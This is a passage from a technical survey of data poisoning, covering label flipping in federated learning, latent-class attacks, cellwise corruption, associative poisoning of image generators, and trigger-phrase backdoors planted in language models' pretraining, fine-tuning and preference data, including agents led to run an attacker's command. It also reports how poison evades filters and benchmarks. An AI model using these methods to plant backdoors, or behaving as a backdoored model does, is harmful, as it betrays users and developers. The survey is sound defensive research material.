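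In *FedTrident*, Liu and Papadimitratos (2026) studied networks that judge road surfaces from vehicle cameras, where errors are a safety risk. They made 30 of 100 vehicles malicious. In three tasks with three to six classes, the attackers relabelled water as dry road, gravel as asphalt, or severely uneven road as smooth. Across six network designs, recall on the source class fell by an average of 43 points. Overall accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points, which a developer would probably notice.

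In a fourth task, with 27 classes, the attackers relabelled wet mud as smooth, dry asphalt. ResNet-18's recall on wet mud fell from 73.2% to 42.0%, but its overall accuracy fell only from 60.6% to 59.5%. Each class makes up 1/27 of the test set, so the lost recall on wet mud lowers overall accuracy by about 1.15 points, which is roughly the whole drop.

Replacing the average with a more robust rule may not help. Krum, a rule that keeps only the update closest to the others in each round, raised ResNet-18's wet-mud recall only from 42.0% to 45.3% and cut overall accuracy to 50.3%. Honest vehicles that drive on different roads also send different updates, so an unusual update isn't necessarily malicious.

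FedTrident, Liu and Papadimitratos's proposed defence, looks for the two classes an attack seems to involve and compares only the output-layer weights for those classes. It discards suspicious updates, excludes vehicles that keep sending them, and subtracts those vehicles' past contributions from the model. With FedTrident, wet-mud recall was 74.8%, slightly higher than without an attack.

Perifanis and Pavlidis instead tested FLTrust, in which the server trains on a small clean dataset of its own (here, 1,000 sketches) and gives more weight to participants whose updates point in a similar direction to the server's. This reduced the attack's success from 12.6% to 0.8% with three malicious participants, but didn't help when all ten were malicious.

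### When the model generates images

Flipped labels have a different effect on a model that draws an image for a requested label. If an attacker relabels handwritten threes as twos, some requests for a two produce a three. In this case, the damage depends on the size of the target class. In the analysis by Shah and Ghosh (2026), in *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs*, the share of wrong images is

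β = f / (n_t + f),

where f is the number of relabelled records and n_t the number of genuine target records. If an attacker relabels 500 threes as twos, β is about 9% with 5,000 genuine twos but 50% with only 500. Attackers can increase β further by training on the relabelled records several times.

Shah and Ghosh argue that image-quality scores that ignore labels would miss this attack, which is plausible because flipping labels doesn't change the training images. They also predict that the images generated for the target label move away from the genuine class slowly at first, in proportion to β². Their measurements don't support this. On one set of handwritten characters, the distance between the clean and poisoned distributions was 0.4 without an attack, 39.9 at β = 0.09 and 30.9 at β = 0.23. By the formula, it should have grown more than sixfold between the last two values. The near-zero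 starting value may come from comparing a clean generator with itself, in which case part of the initial jump could be ordinary variation between training runs.

### Hiding an unknown class inside a known one

When an attacker flips only some of a class's labels, the remaining correct labels conflict with the wrong ones. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2026) describes an attack that avoids this conflict by using a class for which the model has no label. The attacker adds examples of this latent class to the training data under the label of a known class and, unlike in a backdoor attack, needs no trigger. An access-control system might then learn to treat a particular kind of intruder as an authorised person.

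In a test on CIFAR-10, the researchers removed one of the ten classes from the list of possible answers and gave all its training images the label of another class, the target. They trained a model for each of the 90 possible pairs of removed and target classes. On average, the models assigned 93.4% of new images of the removed class to the target class. Their accuracy on the other nine classes was 93.0%, compared with 93.5% for clean models. On a ten-class subset of TinyImageNet, the attack succeeded 77.2% of the time, and accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.6%.

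A clean nine-class model also has to assign an unfamiliar image to one of its nine classes, so it might well label a truck as a car without any attack. Because each image gets only one label, a clean model's success rate, averaged over all nine possible targets, is exactly one in nine, or 11.1%. Almost all of the 93.4% on CIFAR-10 is therefore due to the attack.

The attack used a lot of poisoned data, though. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so half of the images with the target label were mislabeled, and the overall poisoning rate was 11%. Fewer poisoned images might be enough, since no correct labels counteract the wrong ones, but these experiments don't show how few.

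Testing the known classes one by one would not reveal the problem, because the test data contain no examples of the latent class. The researchers' detector therefore examines the model itself. It doesn't use the training data, but it does need a few clean images of each known class, 30 in these experiments. It has three steps:

1. For each known class, the detector finds the internal features that the network needs to recognise it. It does this by learning a mask that preserves the correct prediction when it keeps those features and weakens the prediction when it keeps only the others. It then averages the masked features over the 30 images to get a typical feature vector for the class.
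2. It starts with a random image and adjusts it until the network confidently assigns it to a known class, while keeping its features as different as possible from all the typical vectors.
3. It repeats this from 64 random starting points and, among the confidently classified images, picks the one that least resembles the known classes. If the resemblance is below a threshold, the detector flags the model and names the class assigned to that image as the likely target.

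Resemblance is the average cosine similarity between the image's features and the typical vector of each known class, with negative similarities counted as zero. In principle, a clean network should be confident only about images that share features with a known class. A network that has learned to label aeroplanes as "cats" can also classify an image as "cat" based on aeroplane features, and the search tries to find those features.

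The detector can also produce smoother versions of these images for a person to inspect. On CIFAR-10, the smoother versions often showed recognisable traces of the latent class, such as cross shapes for aeroplanes and horns for deer.

Yang and colleagues measured detection with the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing. They counted a detection only if the detector also identified the right target class. Their detector scored 0.89 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on TinyImageNet, while two existing backdoor detectors, Neural Cleanse and MM-BD, scored between 0.36 and 0.60. However, the evaluation included only ten clean models per dataset, so one false alarm changes the measured false-alarm rate by ten percentage points. Anyone screening many models, most of them clean, would need a much more precise estimate of that rate.

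## Corrupting chosen features and the links between them

An attacker who can edit feature values can change just one value in each record. Most of every record is then still genuine, but a defence that sorts whole records into good and bad may find almost none that are entirely good.

### Few wrong values, many damaged records

Suppose a lender holds five records with four features each, and an attacker changes four of the 20 values:

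| Record | Age | Income | Debt | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **changed** | clean | clean | clean |
| 2 | clean | **changed** | clean | clean |
| 3 | clean | clean | **changed** | clean |
| 4 | clean | clean | clean | **changed** |
| 5 | clean | clean | clean | clean |

Only 20% of the values in each column are wrong, but four of the five records contain an error. If the attacker had made all four changes in record 1, the other four records would be intact.

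Statisticians call corruption of scattered individual values cellwise and corruption of whole records casewise. Random errors can do the same damage. *Cellwise Outliers* (Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2026) shows that if each value independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, a record with d values contains at least one error with probability 1 − 0.95^d, which is 51% for 14 columns and 97% for 70. An attacker who places the errors deliberately can reach every record in a 70-column table by changing one value in each, or 1.4% of all values.

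Many robust methods discard or down-weight suspicious records, and they need at least half of the records to be clean. According to Hubert and colleagues, an attacker can get around this by corrupting only some of the values in each record. For a large family of estimates of the data's centre, those that rotate along with the data, corrupting about 1/d of the values in each of the d columns is enough to push the estimate arbitrarily far. With two columns, for example, the attacker can change the first value in half of the records and the second value in the other half, so that the two values in every record add up to a million. All the records then lie on one distant line, and the estimated centre must too.

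Taking the median of each column separately avoids this problem, because a median tolerates errors in almost half of its column. Covariance, which measures how two columns vary together, has no equivalent fix.

### What this does to an estimated mean

Liu, Park and colleagues (2020), in *On Robust Mean Estimation under Coordinate-level Corruption*, calculated how far such an attacker can shift an estimated mean. They assume Gaussian data and measure the error relative to the data's natural spread. If an attacker corrupts 10% of the records completely, even the best possible method has an error of the order of 0.1. If the attacker may instead change a share c of all the values, wherever they are, the error is of the order of

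c × d,

where d is again the number of features. With 100 features, changing 0.1% of the values therefore does about as much harm as corrupting 10% of the records completely, which takes 100 times as many changes. Once c × d reaches one half, the attacker can damage half of the records, and the error has no limit.

The outlook is much better when the features are linked. Liu and colleagues consider records whose features are all linear combinations of a few underlying numbers. Let m be the smallest number of features that someone would have to delete before the rest no longer determined the whole record. The error is then of the order of

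c × d / m.

An attacker has to change m values in a record to make it unrecoverable, so a given number of changes ruins only 1/m as many records as it would if one change per record were enough. If the features are unrelated, m is 1 and there is no such reduction. If 100 features depend on five underlying numbers, m is typically 96, and changing 0.1% of the values causes an error on the order of 0.001 instead of 0.1.

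To get this benefit, the defender has to repair the records before estimating the mean. Filling in missing values is fairly easy if the defender knows how the features are linked. Wrong values are harder to repair because the defender must first find them. Exact repair is possible in principle if fewer than m/2 of a record's values are wrong, but the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

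The experiments cover only missing values. Liu and colleagues hid the smallest values of each feature in five public datasets. Filling the gaps using the other features generally gave a smaller error, sometimes half as large, than filling them with the mean or median of the remaining values. Discarding every record with a gap did worse than all of these.

Links between features can also expose a wrong value that looks normal in its own column. In a dataset of 297 cars that Hubert and colleagues use, the recorded width of the Fiat 500 Abarth is unremarkable overall but suspiciously small for a car with its speed and acceleration.

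### Making a model rely on the wrong feature

Some of the earliest poisoning attacks changed how much a filter relied on particular features. In *Paragraph* (2006), Newsome, Karp and Song attacked a system that learned to block computer worms. The system looked for byte strings that appeared in every known sample of a worm, and blocked any traffic that contained all of them. The attacker put 400 irrelevant strings into every early copy of the worm, so the system learned to require them. A later copy that omitted one of these strings got through. When the system dropped that requirement, the attacker omitted another string. In a simulation with a million vulnerable machines, the worm infected 330,000 of them before the system learned a correct rule, compared with 4,990 without the attack. The training labels were all correct, since every sample was a worm.

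Two years later, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that an attacker can make a filter treat harmless words as evidence of spam. The SpamBayes filter scores each word by how common it is in spam compared with legitimate mail. The attacker sends spam full of ordinary words, which raises their spam scores and makes the filter more likely to flag legitimate messages that contain them. A narrower version uses only words likely to appear in one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. This attack often worked even when the attacker guessed only 30% of the words in the target message.

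Attackers can also target feature selection, in which developers often use an algorithm to choose a small set of useful features. One such algorithm, LASSO, fits a linear model with a penalty that pushes many of the weights to exactly zero, and selects the features whose weights are not zero. In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (2015), Xiao, Biggio and colleagues attacked LASSO in a detector for malicious PDF files. Each of the detector's 114 features was the number of times a certain keyword appeared in a file. The attacker repeatedly adjusted the keyword counts in the poisoned files in whichever direction most increased the model's error.

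With less than 5% of the training data poisoned, LASSO's top 30 features overlapped little more with the original top 30 than a random selection would. Two random sets of 30 from the 114 features share about eight on average. Adding 75 poisoned files to the original 300, which made 20% of the data poisoned, raised the detector's error from 2% to 20%. Ridge regression, which spreads weight over more features, was slightly more robust.

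Xiao and colleagues conclude that an attacker can control feature selection almost arbitrarily. Their experiment shows only that an attacker can make the selection nearly random, which is weaker than getting a chosen feature in or out. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) comes closer to the stronger claim. It proves that, for some datasets, an attacker who can see the data can find one "unstable" feature and get LASSO to select it with a few poisoned records, while an attacker who can't see the data will almost certainly fail. In the PDF experiments, by contrast, attackers did about equally well with the real training data and with a substitute sample. The two results are compatible, since disrupting a selection probably takes less precise knowledge than controlling it.

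Image classifiers can also learn to rely on a planted feature. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers added a small patch to an increasing share of the dog photographs in CIFAR-10. As the share rose, the network misclassified more ships with the patch and more dogs without it. It had learned to use the patch as evidence of a dog and to rely less on the dog itself.

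Such a feature can be tiny. *SoK* (2026), a survey of ways to make data useless for training, describes One-Pixel Shortcut, which changes a limited number of pixels across a whole dataset. Changing one pixel in each 32-by-32 image would alter every image but only 0.1% of the pixels.

### Changing a correlation without changing either feature's frequency

The patch attack links a feature to a label, but an attacker can also link two features to each other. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs of people, in which half wear a hat and half, independently, wear glasses. The attacker adds glasses to 150 people who have only a hat and removes them from 150 who have only glasses.

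| | Before: glasses | Before: no glasses | After: glasses | After: no glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hat | 250 | 250 | 400 | 100 |
| No hat | 250 | 250 | 100 | 400 |

There are still 500 people with hats and 500 with glasses. The correlation between two yes-or-no features is

(p₁₁p₀₀ − p₁₀p₀₁) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) · q₁(1 − q₁)),

where p₁₁ is the share of people with both features, p₀₀ the share with neither, p₁₀ and p₀₁ the shares with only one of them, and p₁ and q₁ the overall frequencies of the two features. Before the attack, this is (0.25 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.25)/0.25 = 0. Afterwards it is (0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1)/0.25 = 0.6.

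| Statistic | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of photographs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Frequency of hats | 50% | 50% |
| Frequency of glasses | 50% | 50% |
| Variance of each feature | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Share with both | 25% | 40% |
| Glasses among people with hats | 50% | 80% |
| Glasses among people without hats | 50% | 20% |
| Covariance | 0 | 0.15 |
| Correlation | 0 | 0.6 |
| Mutual information (natural units) | 0 | 0.19 |

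Mutual information measures how much knowing one feature reveals about another. Like covariance and correlation, it depends on the two features jointly, so testing one feature at a time would miss a change in the link between them.

The attack is sizable, since it alters 30% of the photographs. An attacker who could only add photographs would need to add 1,500, half with both features and half with neither, to reach the same correlation.

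### Associative poisoning

Mohus, Li and Yang (2025) used this method against image generators in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*. They wanted a generator to reproduce a false link between two features while its images still looked normal and showed each feature about as often as before. The attacker controls only the training data.

They attacked two pairs of features in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs: a slightly open mouth with lipstick, and high cheekbones with being male. In Recipe1M, a collection of food photographs and recipes, they paired olive oil with eggs and vanilla extract with baking soda. The generators were Diffusion-GAN and a diffusion model called DDPM-IP. For each combination, the researchers trained ten models on clean data and ten on poisoned data, then used classifiers to detect the features in the generated images.

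Rather than edit photographs, they replaced them. To link A with B, the attacker does two things:

1. Replace some records that have only A with the same number that have both A and B.
2. Replace an equal number of records that have only B with records that have neither.

The first step makes B more common, the second makes it less common by the same amount, and neither changes the frequency of A. If the features start out independent, the correlation rises in proportion to the number of replacements. The attacker can also weaken or reverse an existing link.

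The guarantee covers only the two chosen features. A new photograph also has its own background, hair and expression, so the frequencies of other features may shift.

The table gives the average correlation in the generated images. The last column compares the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard quality score that measures how much generated images differ from the training images, so higher is worse.

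| Feature pair | Generator | Correlation, clean | Correlation, poisoned | Significant change in FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open mouth, lipstick | Diffusion-GAN | 0.131 | 0.483 | Higher |
| High cheekbones, male | Diffusion-GAN | −0.135 | 0.440 | Higher |
| Open mouth, lipstick | DDPM-IP | 0.018 | 0.201 | None |
| High cheekbones, male | DDPM-IP | −0.063 | 0.161 | None |
| Olive oil, eggs | Diffusion-GAN | −0.143 | −0.117 | None |
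| Vanilla extract, baking soda | Diffusion-GAN | 0.000 | 0.275 | Lower |

All six correlations rose significantly, although the one between olive oil and eggs rose very little. The generators reproduced only part of the planted link. The planned replacements would have raised the correlation between cheekbones and gender in the training data from about −0.25 to 0.94. Mohus and colleagues suggest that generators capture such relationships only approximately, and that classifier errors hide some of the effect.

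These attacks were very large. The one on cheekbones and gender required replacing 70,170 photographs, 58% of the training set. Half of the replacements had to show men with high cheekbones, but the held-out set they came from would have had only about 5,300 such photographs. The researchers must therefore have either used many photographs several times, which a search for duplicates would reveal, or made fewer replacements than planned. In a separate test on open mouths and lipstick, the correlation in the generated images rose significantly when the attacker controlled 10% of the data, but not at 5%.

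Mohus and colleagues describe the FID scores of clean and poisoned generators as nearly identical, but three of the six comparisons differ significantly, and in one of those the poisoned generator has the better score. They reasonably argue that a developer would have no clean generator to compare with. FID also compares each generator with its own training data, so a generator that faithfully copies a poisoned dataset can score well.

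None of the 12 comparisons found a significant difference in how often a feature appeared in the generated images, but this is weak evidence that the frequencies stayed the same. They varied a lot between training runs, and with only ten models in each group, a test could easily miss a substantial shift. High cheekbones, for example, appeared in 45% of the training photographs, but their frequency in the generated images ranged from 6% to 51% across the 20 Diffusion-GAN models.

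The attack was much less reliable on continuous features. The researchers tried to strengthen or weaken the correlations between the average amounts of red, green and blue in CelebA photographs. In theory, an attacker can do this by swapping values between records, which leaves each feature's mean and variance unchanged, but the researchers replaced photographs with the closest available matches. Only one of the six attacks on Diffusion-GAN changed the correlation significantly. On DDPM-IP, both attempts to weaken a correlation worked, but an attempt to strengthen the correlation between green and blue weakened it and raised the average level of both colours.

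## Corrupting chosen topics in the training data of language and image generators

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. Web text has no labels for class or age, so an attacker who wants to corrupt only part of the model's behaviour has to choose the target by content. The target can be a topic, such as vaccines, or a rarely used trigger phrase. For an image generator, which learns from captioned pictures, it can be a concept that appears in the captions.

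The equation ε = απ still applies, with tokens in place of records. Suppose a corpus has 100 billion tokens and an attacker adds one million, so that ε is 0.001%. The effect on the target depends on how much genuine text the corpus already contains about it:

| Target | Genuine tokens about it | Group share, π | Group poisoning rate, α | Poisoned share of all text about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
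| Broad topic | 1 billion | 1% | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| Narrow topic | 2 million | 0.002% | 0.5 | 33% |
| Unused trigger phrase | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 100% |

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 well-established facts, such as the capital of France, and varied the share of statements that were false. When 10% were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when 50% were false, and to over 55% when at least 90% were. The abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50% upwards, but the detailed results don't support that. With 50% false statements, the models still gave false answers less than half the time, probably because they had already learned the right ones in their original training. The added text consisted only of statements about these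 facts, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the same statements are a tiny part of a large corpus.

### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, published in October 2025 by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and university researchers, tested the trigger-phrase case. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. They counted the attack as successful if a model wrote gibberish after a particular phrase and normal text otherwise.

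They measured this with perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on 260 billion tokens. The largest model trained on about twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an already trained model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

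An attack that uses a trigger phrase could plausibly need about the same number of poisoned documents however large the training corpus is. The extra clean documents don't mention the phrase, so they don't contradict the poisoned ones, and larger models also learn more from each example. But a larger corpus usually contains more genuine text about a natural topic such as vaccines. If the corpus doubles, the number of genuine vaccine articles roughly doubles too, so 250 false ones make up about half as large a share of the topic.

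The study tested whether a trigger could make a model produce gibberish, switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests. It therefore doesn't show that 250 articles could change a model's answers about vaccines. It also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

### Preferences between real brands

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, used natural topics and no trigger. They tried to make models favour one of two rivals (Citroën or Renault, Boeing or Airbus, Pfizer or Moderna). They trained models of five sizes from scratch on ordinary web text mixed with short texts praising one rival. They then tested whether each model assigned a higher probability to new statements favouring that rival than to the same statements with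 the names swapped. A model with no preference would do so about 50% of the time.

The table shows the percentage-point increase over a clean model of the same size. "After" means after fine-tuning on clean examples of instructions and answers.

| Parameters | 0.001% poison, before | 0.001% poison, after | 0.1% poison, before | 0.1% poison, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
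| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the amount of poison seems to have mattered more than its percentage. The models trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. For the smallest model, 0.01% poison was about 260,000 tokens and raised the score by 9.5 points. For the 709-million-parameter model, 0.001% was about 284,000 tokens and raised the score by 11.1 points, even though that model saw 11 times as much clean text. The near-constant number may therefore extend to some natural topics. However, direct comparisons of two brands may be rare even in a large corpus, and the larger model may have made up for the dilution because it learns better from few examples.

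Other evidence suggests that success depends on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, planted a favourable attitude towards Catholicism through fine-tuning data, and found that 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poison also changes during training. No single number or percentage is likely to apply to every topic and training method.

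### Medical misinformation

In one experiment from a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Daniel Alber, Eric Oermann and colleagues replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. They had generated the misinformation, 2,000 articles in all, for five dollars. The replacement increased harmful content by 4.8%, according to a passage from the study quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*.

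A 4.8% rise is small, whether relative or in percentage points. But the most popular open-source medical benchmarks could not detect the poisoned models, according to NYU Langone, the medical centre where Oermann works. This is probably because the benchmarks average over many topics.

The researchers propose checking a model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between medical concepts, such as a drug and the disease it treats. In a simulation, the check caught 91.9% of the harmful content that poisoned models produced. This figure is the check's sensitivity, which doesn't measure false alarms on correct answers. The check depends on the graph covering the relevant facts, but developers can use it without knowing which topic someone has attacked.

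### A false story without its false number

A model can also learn only part of a false claim. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, used real Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, which claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose.

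The researchers further trained a Qwen3.5 model on text that included 100 passages from the posts, 1.76% of the total. They gave 12 prompts about the fires to each of three trained copies, and 15 of the 36 answers falsely reported arrests for arson. The number was 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 false answers came from the ten prompts that didn't mention arson.

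Only seven of those 15 answers gave the number 183. Others reported 13, 18 or 133 arrests, so a developer who searched the answers for the false number would have missed more than half of them.

A second experiment varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that described "arrests for arson" led to false claims of arrests in 58.3% of answers, even when the passages gave the correct number, 24. Passages that gave the wrong number but correctly described charges led to no such claims. The two errors were separate, so a check for one could miss the other.

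In a separate experiment, Tian and Rizoiu measured the general ability of a model trained on false capital cities. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell by 4.39 percentage points. An otherwise identical model trained on the true capitals lost only 0.31 points less, a difference well within the range of chance, so most of the loss came from the extra training. A developer who compared the poisoned model only with the original could notice the drop and still have no reason to suspect false data.

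### Concepts in image generators

An image generator learns a concept mainly from the pictures whose captions mention it. Suppose 20,000 of 100 million captioned pictures show a particular breed of dog. An attacker who adds 5,000 misleading pictures of that breed increases the dataset by only 0.005%, but a fifth of the pictures of the breed are now misleading.

*Nightshade* (2023) showed that specific prompts could be attacked in the text-to-image models of its time. The researchers hoped that such tools would encourage AI developers to license training images instead of taking them without permission. Later work has explored other targets. Associative poisoning, for example, plants a false link between two features instead of corrupting one concept.

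### Whether filtering removes the poison

Before training, developers of language models discard most of the web pages they collect. Graf and colleagues estimated how much planted text would survive this filtering if someone posted it in public comment sections. They simulated the posts on stored copies of web pages and ran the pages through the open-source filters used to build the Dolma 3 corpus.

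Graf and colleagues detected comments on 3.4% of pages. About 71.9% of the planted comments survived the conversion of web pages to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages with surviving comments passed the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives a 0.13% chance that a comment aimed at a randomly chosen page ends up in the training data. By this estimate, getting 250 documents into a corpus would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages, which they consider feasible with automated posting.

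The filters removed most pages with comments, whether or not the comments were malicious. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, and the pass rate for poisoned pages was not significantly different. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In tests, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two thirds of the planted false claims survived because a rewriting model is supposed to keep the meaning of a text.

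Anomaly detectors can do even worse when the poison targets a chosen topic. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples, then tried to find the poison with three text anomaly detectors and a language model that judged the quality of each example. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples.

Draganov and colleagues removed from their poisoned fine-tuning data every detectable reference to the person, country or religion that the attack promoted. The fine-tuned models still picked up the favourable attitude, and none of the 11 data-level defences they tested consistently prevented this. In most of these experiments, however, all of the fine-tuning data were poisoned, which few real attackers could arrange.

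Filtering may also make a narrow topic more vulnerable. *TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes a filter for combined image and text data, warns that filters can remove legitimate examples from some sources more than others. The narrow topic in the first table has two million genuine tokens and one million poisoned ones. If a filter removes half of the genuine text but only a fifth of the poison, the poisoned share rises from 33% to 44%.

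### Whether later training removes the effect

In the brand experiments, fine-tuning on clean examples removed most of the planted preference from the larger models. At 1.3 billion parameters, it reduced the increase in preference from 19.0 points to 2.6. The remaining increase could be partly due to chance, because there were only 20 test statements for each pair of brands.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found a backdoor that lasted much better. They trained Qwen3 models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. One trigger was a file path containing a company's name, which could appear in an ordinary request. With this trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the attacker's command on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter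 agent. When the trigger was a string of rare characters, the larger agent issued the command on only 10.5% of prompts.

These percentages count a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts. An agent with an independent 8% chance of issuing it on each attempt would score 93%. Such an agent is still dangerous, since one malicious command may be enough to cause harm. But this measure isn't comparable with the average preference that Graf and colleagues measured, so the two studies don't settle whether larger models retain poison more or less than smaller ones. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports that earlier evidence on whether fine-tuning works as a remedy is mixed.

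After fine-tuning, developers often train a model on preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with the better one marked. An attacker can move the mark to the other answer in selected pairs, much like flipping a label. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tested this attack together with poisoned fine-tuning data. Poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests made it comply more than 90% of the time when a trigger phrase was present. Preference training on clean data then brought compliance close to zero.

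The backdoor came back when the preference data were poisoned too. The result depended on the training method:

- With direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on the pairs themselves, swapping 1% of the pairs gave almost 100% compliance if 0.5% of the refusal examples were also poisoned. Without poisoned refusal examples, full compliance took 2%.
- With PPO, which first trains a separate model to score answers, swapping 5% of the pairs had little effect on its own but worked in combination with poisoned refusal examples.

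A developer who tested each dataset separately could therefore conclude that neither was dangerous.

A model can also learn a poisoned preference without acting on it much. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) used DPO with 10% poisoned pairs. The share of these pairs on which a Qwen2.5 model favoured the attacker's answer rose from 1.3% to 99.6%, but the model was much less likely to write such answers to new prompts than to favour them in the pairs. This may be because DPO rewards a model for assigning one answer a higher probability than another, even if both remain improbable. These experiments used backdoors, so they don't show how far swapped preferences about a natural topic would spread.

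Preference training on an unrelated subject can weaken a poisoning attack without stopping it, and can also make the model less capable. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), researchers poisoned the worked reasoning that a small Qwen model learned from, then applied direct preference optimization (DPO) with 10,000 examples of correct and incorrect mathematics. The attack's success rate fell but stayed above 50%, and the model's benchmark scores also fell.

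Training a corrupted model on the correct facts can still leave damage that direct questions miss. In one study, Tian and Rizoiu trained models on text in which false capitals had replaced the true ones, and then on the true capitals. When asked directly, the corrected models preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of comparisons. They were also tested with a game in which a model answers seven yes-or-no questions about which of eight cities is a country's capital, and a fixed rule picks a city from the answers. Their answers led to the right capital only 10.8% of the time, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models never trained on the false capitals scored 88.4% after the same corrective training.

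The corrected models rarely chose the false capital either, picking it on 25 of 825 boards. They could still recognise the right city, but they seem to have lost the ability to answer the yes-or-no questions reliably. The damage was much smaller when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them, and game accuracy after correction was then 82.7%. Such a mix of true and false statements is closer to what an outsider could achieve by adding pages to the web. The severe result comes from three runs of one model. In similar tests on Llama and Gemma, the corrective training also damaged models that had never been poisoned.

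## What checks on the whole dataset can and cannot detect

Developers usually judge a classifier by its overall error rate on a test set. The effect of a subpopulation attack on that rate depends on the size of the targeted group and on how much the attack raises the error rate inside and outside it.

### How group damage enters the overall error rate

Let e₁ be the clean model's error rate on the targeted group and e₂ its error rate on all other data. If the group makes up a share π of the test data, the overall error rate is

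πe₁ + (1 − π)e₂.

Poisoning raises e₁ by the target damage T and e₂ by the collateral damage C. Subtracting the old overall rate from the new one leaves

rise in overall error = πT + (1 − π)C.

*Poisoned Acoustics* gives the simpler rule that overall accuracy can't fall by more than the targeted class's share of the data, whatever the model or attack. This holds for the first term, because T can't exceed 100 percentage points. It holds for the whole sum at every T only if C is zero or negative, because when the group fails completely, any collateral damage pushes the total above π.

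Real attacks have exceeded the supposed limit. In the five most damaging CIFAR-10 attacks by Jagielski and colleagues, the targeted groups averaged about 0.7% of the data. If they made up a similar share of the test set, the formula gives an average rise in overall error of about 1.7 points.

| Case | π | T (points) | C (points) | Rise in overall error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group, no collateral damage | 0.5% | 50 | 0 | 0.25 |
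| Small group, some collateral damage | 0.5% | 50 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Large group, no collateral damage | 20% | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| One class of ten, with gains elsewhere | 10% | 69.2 | −3.4 | 3.9 |

The last row is the federated learning attack on dog images, in which gains elsewhere hid more than 40% of the loss.

### Whether a test set can show the rise

Suppose a clean model has an error rate of 5% on a test set of 10,000 records, which is about 500 errors. About 50 of the records belong to the small group in the first row. The poisoned model gets 25 more of them wrong than the clean model does, which raises the total to 525 errors and the error rate to 5.25%.

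The standard error of the original rate, which measures how much it would typically vary from one random test set to another, is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0022,

or 0.22 percentage points. The attack therefore raises the error by only a little more than one standard error. If the developer knows that 5% is normal and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, the alarm threshold is a rise of about 0.36 points. The poisoned model would cross it about 31% of the time. To catch the attack 80% of the time, the developer would need about 48,000 test records.

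Adding test records can't remove the variation that comes from training. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, Tamang (2026) trained five CIFAR-10 networks on the same clean data with different random seeds. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, more than three times the rise in this example.

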